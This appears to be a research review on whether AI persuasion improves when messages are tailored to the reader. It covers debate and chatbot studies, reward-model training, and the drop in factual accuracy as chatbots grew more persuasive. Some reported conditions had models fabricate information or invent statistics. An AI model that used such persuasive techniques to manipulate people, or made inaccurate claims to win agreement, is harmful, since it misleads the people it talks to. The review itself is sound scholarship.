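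The bonus was small and came from the researchers, so people might behave differently with their own money. Participants also saw all six posts on one page, where a post written for someone else may have stood out more than it would in a social media feed. In the second study, AI posts received 13.3% of the bonus on average and human posts 10.5%, a difference about as large as the effect of tailoring.

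### Replies to toxic comments

A system that writes counterspeech, meaning replies to hostile comments online, can tailor each reply to the commenter, the surrounding conversation, or both. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, used LLaMA2-13B, a small model from 2023, to answer toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. The generic version used only the toxic comment as input. Another version added earlier messages in the conversation, and a third added both those messages and ten of the commenter's previous posts.

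One group of 2,444 people rated the replies after seeing only the toxic comments. They rated the third version significantly higher than the generic one, both as a response to the comment and for how likely it was to persuade the commenter to be more civil. A second group of 2,353 people also saw the context, and they rated only the version written without the commenter's previous posts as significantly more likely than the generic one to persuade the commenter. It is therefore unclear whether information about the commenter helped or whether it was enough for the reply to fit the conversation.

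Further training made the replies worse. Cima and colleagues trained other versions of the model on examples of counterspeech or ordinary Reddit replies, and raters found these versions less persuasive than the generic one. In one version, 91% of replies made no recognisable attempt to moderate the commenter's behaviour. The model without this training never failed this way when given the same context, so the training caused the failure. Some automatic measures had ranked the version that failed among the best.

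The raters were guessing how somebody else would react, and nobody asked the commenters themselves. Cima and colleagues mention a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies written to fit the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings about consequences reduced later hateful posting.

### Have newer models changed the result?

The question remains unsettled even with newer models. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still described the evidence as divided. Tailored messages beat generic ones in some studies, but in other large studies tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt.

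GPT-4.5, from 2025, is the newest model in the comparisons of tailored and generic messages above. Its mixed results with donation appeals were not clearly better than GPT-4's results with political messages, but the appeals were 280-character posts, which leave little room to develop a reason for a particular reader. A stronger model might make better use of the same profile, or of a more detailed one.

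Stronger models also write better generic messages, which makes it harder for tailored ones to do much better. In a second study by Meguellati and colleagues, 800 people chose between a human-made phone advert and one with text from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 4. The adverts relied on general principles of persuasion, such as expert endorsement or popularity, and used no information about the reader. Participants preferred the AI advert 59% of the time. The adverts also had different images, so the text may not fully explain the preference, and the study did not test a tailored version.

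## Does knowing the reader make an AI more persuasive in conversation?

A reader profile can add less in a conversation than in a single message, because the AI also learns about the person from what they say. But AI seems to persuade best in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations moved people further than 200-word messages written by the same model, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage in their smaller experiments with GPT-4.

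The two best-known studies of tailoring in conversation report very different effects. One reports an 81% increase in the odds of agreement, and the other a gain of less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the comparison behind the 81% figure.

### Debating GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in 600 short online debates. Participants gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software then paired each participant with GPT-4 or another participant, and randomly assigned them a topic and a side.

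Before learning their side, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They had four minutes to make their case, three to answer their opponent and three to conclude, then rated their agreement again. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's survey answers. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these answers "astutely" to persuade.

The researchers also sorted the 30 topics into three groups by how strong people's opinions on them tend to be. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), gives the examples of keeping the penny in circulation (weak opinions), using animals in research (medium) and considering race in college admissions (strong). The experiment combined two kinds of opponent, each with or without data, with the three groups of topics,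 making 12 conditions of 50 debates each.

Because the sides were random, some people argued for things they opposed. To measure movement towards the opponent, the researchers flipped the rating A of everyone who argued for the proposition:

Ã = 6 − A if the participant argued for it, and Ã = A if they argued against it

Someone who argued for school uniforms and went from 4 to 2 therefore counts as going from 2 to 4, a move of two points towards the opponent. The researchers then compared the odds of a high final rating in each condition with the odds among people who had debated a human who had no data about them.

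| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement, relative to a human without data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81.2% increase in the odds of an outcome means a smaller percentage increase in the number of people who reach it. Suppose 30% of those who debated a human ended above some point on the scale, which gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people. The researchers also expressed the result as a percentage. When GPT-4 with data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812).

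### What the 81% leaves open

The 81.2% figure compares an AI that has the participant's data with a person who doesn't, so it combines the effects of the writer and the information. Later papers sometimes attribute all of it to the information. For example, *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) describes language models as roughly 80% more persuasive when given their opponent's demographics.

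Dividing the odds for GPT-4 with the data by the odds for GPT-4 without it gives 1.812/1.219 = 1.487, an increase of 48.7%. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.07 for this difference, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Because of a calculation error, the original paper reported the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with the data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone can't establish that tailoring gave GPT-4 an advantage.

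The corrected result doesn't show that tailoring failed either, because the interval includes both no gain and a doubling of the odds. With 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. Having this information raised the odds by 48.7% for GPT-4 and lowered them by 15.7% for human debaters. These changes fit the claim, but neither was statistically significant on its own. The best-supported result is still that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than humans without it.

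That advantage was fairly small in absolute terms. In a simpler analysis, people who faced GPT-4 with data moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent, on the five-point scale, than people who faced a human without data. In the other three conditions, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Part of the 0.36 may therefore reflect GPT-4 preventing people from persuading themselves, rather than winning them over to its side. The experiment had no group that rated the topics twice without debating, which would have helped to separate these two effects.

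On topics where people tend to have strong opinions, the increase in odds was 64.2% and not significant (confidence interval −14.7% to +216.1%). The true effect on these topics could be as large as on the others, or larger. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that Yazan and colleagues cite the study for, that tailoring persuades people with weak or moderate opinions but not those with strong ones.

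It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the data. Its replies were one or two sentences long at each stage. They were more analytical than the human replies, but on the researchers' measures, such as emotional tone and pronoun use, they were much the same with and without the data. If the data helped, it may have been by changing which reasons GPT-4 chose. Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, and those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards its position. After adjustment for this belief, the tailored version was still well ahead of the human baseline, at +70.2%.

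### A gain of 0.43 points

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to measure a small gain. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three studies with nearly 77,000 participants, covering 19 language models and 707 political positions. Conversations lasted two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

For each of the three tailoring methods (prompts, fine-tuning and a reward model), the researchers randomly varied whether the system had a profile. Without a profile, the average persuasive effect was 8.5 points. Across all methods and studies, a profile added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). So a chatbot that starts with no information might move the baker from 20 to 28.5, while one with her profile might move her to 28.9.

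This interval excludes both zero and a full point as the average gain. The estimates for the separate methods, all below one point, are less precise. For the two open-source Llama models in the second study, the gain was 0.02 points after fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, 0.89 with the reward model, 0.94 with both and 0.25 with neither. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so these differences are weak evidence that the reward model makes better use of a profile than the other methods. The reward model also showed no such advantage with commercial models in the third study, where the gain was 0.35 points with it and 0.77 without.

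Other changes to the chatbot mattered more. Most of the figures below are averages over several models.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Adding the reward model to the Llama models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 |
| Adding the reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
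| Giving the system a reader profile | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning the Llama models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

The first row compares the March 2025 version of GPT-4o with the August 2024 version. The researchers treat the two as equal in size and attribute the difference to post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed.

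The reward model had its greatest effect on the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. It raised that model's persuasive effect by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign with little money would probably gain more from training a reward model than from buying data about voters.

The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation, in which the chatbot and the reward model can already use what the person says. The total gain from adapting to the person could be larger.

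### Facts did better than moral reframing

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight instructions in every conversation. The basic one was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each described a strategy, and the last described all six and let the chatbot choose. They took the strategies from research on political persuasion. The "debate" instruction, for example, drew on speeches in the UK Parliament, and "deep canvassing" meant asking people about their views and listening before making any argument.

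The table compares each instruction with the basic one across all the studies. It also gives the average information density in the third study, measured as the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot made per conversation.

| Instruction | Points compared with the basic instruction | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Choose among the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
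| Debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Reframe in moral terms | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction, which gave the chatbot no strategy. Reframing had helped in Feinberg and Willer's experiments, but those compared one moral appeal with another, not with a chatbot that could produce twenty facts. The reframing chatbots still moved people by roughly 7.5 points compared with the control group. Most of the shortfall came from the third study, where reframing was 1.8 points behind the basic instruction. In the earlier studies, the differences were smaller and not significant.

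Reframing may have done badly because it left less room for information. A chatbot with this instruction might have told the grandfather a lot about the town's heritage but only one or two facts about the closure. It also had to infer his moral values, and even the full profiles gave only indirect clues to them, such as his ideology and party.

Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. The reward model also led the Llama models to make about one more claim per conversation, although its only task was to predict changes of opinion.

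This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't prove that making more claims persuades people. The researchers randomised the instructions, which also changed the tone and structure of the conversations. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but it was based on only eight instructions and had an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. In the third study, chatbots that stressed how many other people agreed made 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as chatbots with the basic instruction, but were 0.9 points less persuasive. Statistics about what other people think may be less persuasive than statistics about the policy itself.

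### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. To check the method, two professional fact-checkers rated the claims in 198 messages, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84.

Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the share fell when they were instructed to use facts and evidence. For the newer GPT-4o, it fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in the second study and from 82% to 72% in the third.

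Other changes that raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

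False claims did not appear to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts. It was 0.7 points less persuasive, but that difference was not significant. Across all the conditions, chatbots that made more false claims were also no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. The errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims than a cause of persuasion. However, the fabrication instruction increased inaccuracy so little that it was a weak test of how persuasive a chatbot could be if it fabricated much more.

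The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the best model, instruction, training and use of profiles. They used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, then looked at how far those participants' views had moved. The persuasive effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points. The chatbots in these 500 conversations made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. That is almost seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

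### A month later

In the first study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month. In one set of conversations, GPT-4o's persuasive effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points, so 36% of it remained. In a second set, on a wider range of issues, it had fallen from 9.0 to 3.8 points, leaving 42%.

Reading a single message had a smaller initial effect than talking to GPT-4o, but a larger share of it lasted. The message's effect fell from 6.1 points to 3.0, while the conversation's lead over it shrank from nearly three points to 0.2. Conversation may therefore change what people say immediately afterwards more than what they go on to believe, although this comparison covers only one model and ten issues.

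If the gain from a profile fades at the same rate as the rest of the effect, less than 0.2 points of the original 0.43 would be left after a month. Detecting a difference that small would take an even larger study than this one.

### Experiments with an untailored chatbot

Some prominent experiments on AI persuasion can't measure how much tailoring adds because the AI tailored its arguments in every conversation. Yazan and colleagues point out this limitation in a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

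Hause Lin and colleagues had the same problem in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). As Yazan and colleagues describe it, chatbots in the first three experiments tailored their answers to participants' stated political preferences. When Lin's group later analyzed which strategies had worked best, tailoring ranked first, but the analysis couldn't rule out that the most tailored conversations had been better in other ways too. The fourth experiment therefore added a group whose chatbot didn't tailor its answers, and there was no significant difference between the groups. This test is more reliable than the earlier analysis, although a non-significant result would also be expected if the true gain were as small as 0.43 points.

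Timm and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment, in which 33 people each debated GPT-4o-mini four times and read two written arguments. The debates covered fairly uncontroversial topics, such as limits on space tourism. In one debate, the model received the participant's age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and personality scores. It moved people toward its position 34% of the time, compared with 43% for the plain version. The margins of error, about 17 percentage points, were too wide to tell which version was more persuasive.

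The plain version also wasn't fully generic, because its prompt contained the participant's opinion and a short explanation of it, so the experiment tested what demographics and personality add to that. Much of the text in the tailored replies sympathised with participants and restated their views, which left less room for arguments. The most successful version, at 51%, combined tailoring with invented statistics and had several copies of the model discuss each reply in private first. Its success can't be credited to tailoring, since it differed from the plain version in all these ways.

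The most recent of these experiments used GPT-5.4 and a topic on which nobody had an existing opinion. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved of the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After questioning an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

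The assistant gave everyone the same prewritten counterarguments, but presented them in one of four ways. Half of the participants got explanations tailored to their work, studies or hobbies. The assistant told them it was doing this and used analogies from those areas, so it might have explained flood risk to a baker in terms of ovens and dough. Separately, half of the participants got a warm assistant, which praised their questions and used emojis.

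The assistant with neither tailored explanations nor warmth was the most persuasive. Adding either feature alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points. With both, the loss was 3.6 points smaller than with the plain version, a difference that was not significant. The two separate reductions were only just significant (p = 0.03 for each), and with about 100 people in each group, their true size could be quite different.

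The tailored explanations were about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these may have diluted the arguments. Or people may have noticed an attempt to win them over. When the researchers adjusted for the answers' length and readability, neither tailoring nor warmth on its own had a significant effect. But tailoring and warmth had changed both length and readability, so the adjustment can't show which of them was responsible.

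Participants' decisions followed a different pattern from their confidence. Across the four versions of the assistant, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between versions. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. The assistant seems to have had considerable influence even without tailoring, but the stakes were imaginary and there was no comparison group that reconsidered the decision without an assistant.

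The tailoring in this test was superficial, since the reasons never changed. Tailoring the substance may work better. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mingzhe Yang and colleagues in which an AI matched its explanations to the criteria people used for their own decisions, and people agreed with its advice more often in two of three tasks. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jeffrey Basoah and colleagues in which chatbots imitated the way participants' own social group speaks, and people relied on those chatbots less.

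## Why do the studies disagree about tailoring?

Tailoring helped in some of these experiments, made no detectable difference in others, and backfired in a few. Results were also mixed before language models. As Rescala and colleagues note, Teeny and colleagues proposed in 2021 that researchers ask when microtargeting works instead of whether it does. Researchers have since suggested several answers, more than one of which could be right.

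### Different comparisons and outcomes

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Two of the best-known positive results come from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) and from the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. Neither mainly compares tailored and generic arguments from the same source.

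| Experiment | What the writer knew | Compared with | Outcome | Did tailoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Personality or moral values | Mostly messages for someone else | Ratings, stated prices | Often |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics, party | Human debaters without the data | Agreement | Unclear, as the AI also differed from the humans |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics, politics | Generic messages | Agreement | No |
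| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Opinion, reasons, demographics, politics | Chatbots without a profile | Agreement | Slightly |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic posts | Donations, ratings | Slightly, in one of two studies |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies, hobbies | The same assistant without them | Confidence, decisions | No |

The last four studies isolate the gain from tailoring, and none found a large one. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without data about the reader, but their estimate was too imprecise to contradict the others.

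Confusion about comparison groups can also affect the design of new experiments. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a "consensus" that tailoring is decisive and cites the 81.2% increase in odds from the GPT-4 debates, as if that figure compared the same persuader with and without data. The researchers therefore planned to tailor the text for every AI model they tested and give only the control group a neutral, untailored text, so their design can't measure what tailoring adds.

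*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) can't show whether tailoring gives AI an advantage over people, because the AI tailored its arguments in only one of the 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. That comparison came from the GPT-4 debates and had 300 participants. Across all 12 comparisons, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The search ended in May 2025 and studies needed a human comparison group, so Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment would not have qualified. There is therefore more research on tailoring than the single comparison suggests.

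Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because the studies measured different outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. So tailoring could improve ratings of a message without changing behaviour. The opposite happened in Caffier and colleagues' second study, where tailoring raised donations slightly but didn't raise the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts.

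### Did the AI have the right information?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had both worked on the personality studies, responded to Hackenburg and Margetts in a 2024 letter. They argued that the experiment's null result was unsurprising because it had used "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". In Yazan and colleagues' summary of the argument, tailoring to a trait shouldn't help if the person gives that trait no weight. The grandfather is seventy-four, but if he doesn't think as a pensioner when he judges a traffic plan, a message about pensioners gives him no reason to support it. On this view, it would be better to tailor messages to personality traits or moral values. Teeny and Matz also argued that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough.

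In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that GPT-4 had tailored the messages only marginally. But they called the argument about demographics "puzzling", since decades of research show that party, race, age and gender play a large role in political attitudes and responses to messages. Campaigns can also obtain these facts about voters, unlike psychological traits. And their experiment had measured changes in attitude, which several of the studies cited in the letter had not.

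This doesn't fully answer Teeny and Matz, because a trait can predict an opinion without being one of the person's reasons for it. Older residents might oppose the Saturday closure because more of them drive. An argument about parking would then suit them better than one about age.

Still, demographics can be useful. Timm and colleagues report that when Tappin's group used a small set of demographics to target messages, this was 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best message. Unlike GPT-4, Tappin's group didn't have to guess how people would respond, so the problem may be how well a model uses information as well as which information it has.

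More detailed profiles haven't clearly made tailoring more effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, tailoring to profiles that included people's own reasons added only 0.43 points, and Timm and colleagues' very small experiment with personality scores found no clear benefit. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), it is premature to conclude that psychological data work better than demographics, because the studies differ in many other ways.

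Teeny and Matz have since developed their position in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), which classifies experiments by what information they use, how complex the tailoring is and how they deliver the message. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny gives the example of a science-fiction fan who receives an advert for a fantasy film but dislikes dragons and elves. A more detailed profile could prevent that mistake.

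To test this argument directly, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how much each trait or concern matters to their judgment of the issue. Otherwise the argument is hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any failure of tailoring by saying that it targeted a trait that didn't matter to readers' judgment.

### Messages written to stereotypes

An AI can have useful information and still write a poor message with it. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, examined this in three experiments with 618 people in China. GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages, one for people high in a personality trait and one for people low in it. Participants read both and used an 11-point scale, with one message at each end, to rate which was more persuasive, which made them feel more positive and which made them more likely to act. If matching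 messages to personality works, people high in the trait should lean further towards the "high" message than people low in the trait do.

The first experiment used messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches, tailored to openness or conscientiousness. Matching had a significant effect only for the vaccine messages tailored to conscientiousness. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 had changed the substance of the messages along with the style. For less open people, it listed a smartwatch's practical uses, such as health data, calls and payments. For open people, it called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about its functions, which are the main reasons to buy one. GPT-4 had apparently written for a stereotype of an artistic person.

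In the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to cover the same core features in both versions. Nearly all the tests then showed significant matching effects, of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. In the third experiment, they used the same method on five new topics, including music festivals and disaster relief, and 16 of 18 tests showed significant effects.

This suggests that keeping the content fixed helps reveal the benefit of matching, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to fixed or free content, since each experiment had its own participants. Each combination of topic and trait also had only one pair of messages. The only matching effect in the first experiment (0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations) was larger than any of the significant effects in the second, so changes in content can evidently exaggerate the benefit of matching as well as hide it.

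Xu and colleagues also found that people, regardless of their own personality, tended to prefer a festival message written for extraverts and a donation message written for agreeable people. The researchers call these preferences topic stereotypes, meaning shared expectations about how a message on a subject should sound. Neither style had a clear advantage for bottled water, which they had chosen as a neutral topic.

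For the festival, the average preference for the extravert message was 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from the neutral midpoint. The largest matching effect in the third experiment was a gap of 0.68 between people high and low in a trait. Even if the gap for the festival had been that large, the less extraverted half would have been only about 0.34 below the average. They would still have leaned towards the extravert message by roughly 0.3, so tailoring the advert to their personality would have given them the version they liked less.

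This could explain why generic messages do so well, since a writer who knows nothing about the reader will probably use the style that suits the topic. But Xu and colleagues didn't include generic messages in their study. They also relied on three psychologists to choose the expected stereotypes. And because they used only one pair of messages per combination, people may simply have preferred the better advert.

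Yazan and colleagues' assistant used fixed arguments, but tailoring still made it less persuasive when its tone was neutral. The assistant announced its tailoring, while GPT-4 was instructed not to mention the personality traits, which may explain some of the difference in results.

### A conversation already adapts

A chatbot without a profile of its reader can still tailor its argument to what the reader types. If a baker mentions that her flour arrives at ten, the chatbot can suggest an earlier delivery. Researchers would still count its argument as untailored, so their experiments measure only what a profile adds to the tailoring that already happens in conversation.

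The "untailored" group can differ a lot between experiments. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), a study of pro-environmental behaviour, one chatbot asked for details such as age, hobbies and location in the first two of five rounds. The untailored chatbot asked no personal questions and followed a predetermined persuasive strategy throughout. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for its own ranking of three companies, and the researchers separately varied whether it tailored its style and whether it used the person's context. Participants in every group could reply freely and ask questions, so even an AI that did neither could respond to their objections.

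If this adaptation hides the value of a profile, tailoring should help more when the untailored version adapts less. The evidence for this is weak. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that simulated users in the pro-environmental study responded to the tailored chatbot, but real people showed no significant difference in behaviour. Hackenburg and Margetts also found no gain from tailoring a single message, even though an untailored message can't adapt to its reader at all.

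It is also unclear how much people's replies help an AI to persuade them. Argyle and colleagues kept the main arguments similar and found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic message. In a combined analysis of three factors, Hölbling and colleagues estimated that AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 standard deviations higher in conversations than in single messages. But the analysis included only 12 results, and they warned that it might overfit the data. When they tested the format on its own, it made no significant difference.

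Adaptation within the conversation may help explain why profiles add so little to chatbots' persuasiveness, but it can't explain why they also added little to GPT-4's single messages.

### Facts and fit

The amount of information in an argument may matter more than how well it fits the reader. The main evidence comes from four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. In the first three, people discussed UK policies with an AI or a person, and the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information.

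The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, received about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than they did.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters made more claims afterwards but weren't significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval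 from −1.7 to 1.6.

The limits reduced the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so accuracy does not seem to have been what persuaded people. Under the limits, people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7.

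These results leave open whether fit matters, because the experiments didn't compare tailored with untailored arguments, and all the persuaders could adapt to what the other person said. A 50-word reply also leaves less room to address someone's particular worry, so the word limits may have reduced tailoring along with information.

The human persuaders' own accounts provide some evidence against the idea that fitting an argument to a person makes it more persuasive. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approaches, and someone may appeal to a person's values without understanding them well.

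Making many claims could substitute for knowing the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that with more claims, a person may be more likely to meet the argument they are most receptive to. Suppose there are ten possible reasons for the Saturday closure, and only the one about delivery vans would persuade the baker. An AI that picks three at random has a 30% chance of including it, and one that picks nine has a 90% chance. A profile that showed the AI which reason to use would raise the chance by 70 percentage points in the first case but only 10 in the second. The researchers' data fit this explanation and simpler ones equally well, such as each claim adding a little or a long list making the case look strong.

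Information may also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. The paper cites earlier work which found that information-dense conversations were less effective at producing political action. In the fourth experiment, the AI instead gave people concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6% of it. This experiment again compared AI with people and did not include an untailored AI.

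### An experiment to separate the explanations

One large experiment could test these explanations together. It would use the same model, issues and outcomes throughout, and vary three things:

- the profile: none, demographics, the concerns the person said mattered most on this issue, or another person's concerns
- the format: a single message, a chat that follows a fixed plan, or a chat that responds freely
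- the content: five claims that are the same for everyone, five that the AI chooses, or twenty that it chooses

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Demographics are the wrong data | The person's own concerns help, but demographics don't |
| Models write to stereotypes | Tailoring by demographics works better when the claims are fixed than when the AI chooses them |
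| Conversation already adapts | A profile helps in single messages and fixed chats, but adds little to free ones |
| Facts matter more than fit | Twenty claims beat five by more than any profile adds |
| Many claims replace a profile | A profile adds less with twenty claims than with five |

The group that reads arguments tailored to another person's concerns would show whether any gain came from the fit to the reader or only from more specific arguments. The researchers would need to measure agreement and a real decision, not just ratings of the message, and ask the same questions again a month later.

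This design has 36 groups. If answers again have a standard deviation of 25 points, the study would need about 2,500 people per group, or roughly 90,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* had nearly 77,000. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would reduce the number needed, but testing whether a gain differs between formats or types of content would increase it.

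## Do tailored arguments improve understanding and reasoning?

Most of the experiments so far measured agreement or ratings. To find out whether an argument has taught the baker something or helped her reason better, researchers need other measures:

- factual knowledge: what she remembers about the proposal, or how many questions about it she can answer
- reasons: how many valid reasons she can give for her view, and how good they are
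- the other side's case: how well she can state the arguments against her view
- accuracy: how often she is right about whether a claim is true
- calibration: how well her confidence matches how often she is right

A common measure of calibration, which also rewards accuracy, is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is her confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If she is 80% sure, a right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong answer scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25.

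Changing someone's mind is not evidence of improvement on any of these measures, because a false claim can increase the baker's agreement and a fair explanation can leave it unchanged.

### Answering a believer's own reasons

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on correcting false beliefs with AI. The researchers suspected that standard rebuttals of conspiracy theories fail because people can believe the same theory for different reasons. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who rated it at 50 or above.

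Each participant in the treatment group then had a three-round conversation, averaging about eight minutes, with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of the theory. The chatbot's prompt included the participant's rating and reasons. The control group chatted with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

In the first study, with 774 people, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. After the conversation, 27% of the treatment group rated the theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. In a second, larger study, belief fell 12.3 points more in the treatment group than in the control group.

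The effect also lasted. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first study after ten days and two months, belief had not changed significantly since the conversation. But in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, only about 40% of the effect remained after a month. This may be because people often hear new arguments about political issues but rarely hear new evidence for a conspiracy theory, though neither experiment tested this.

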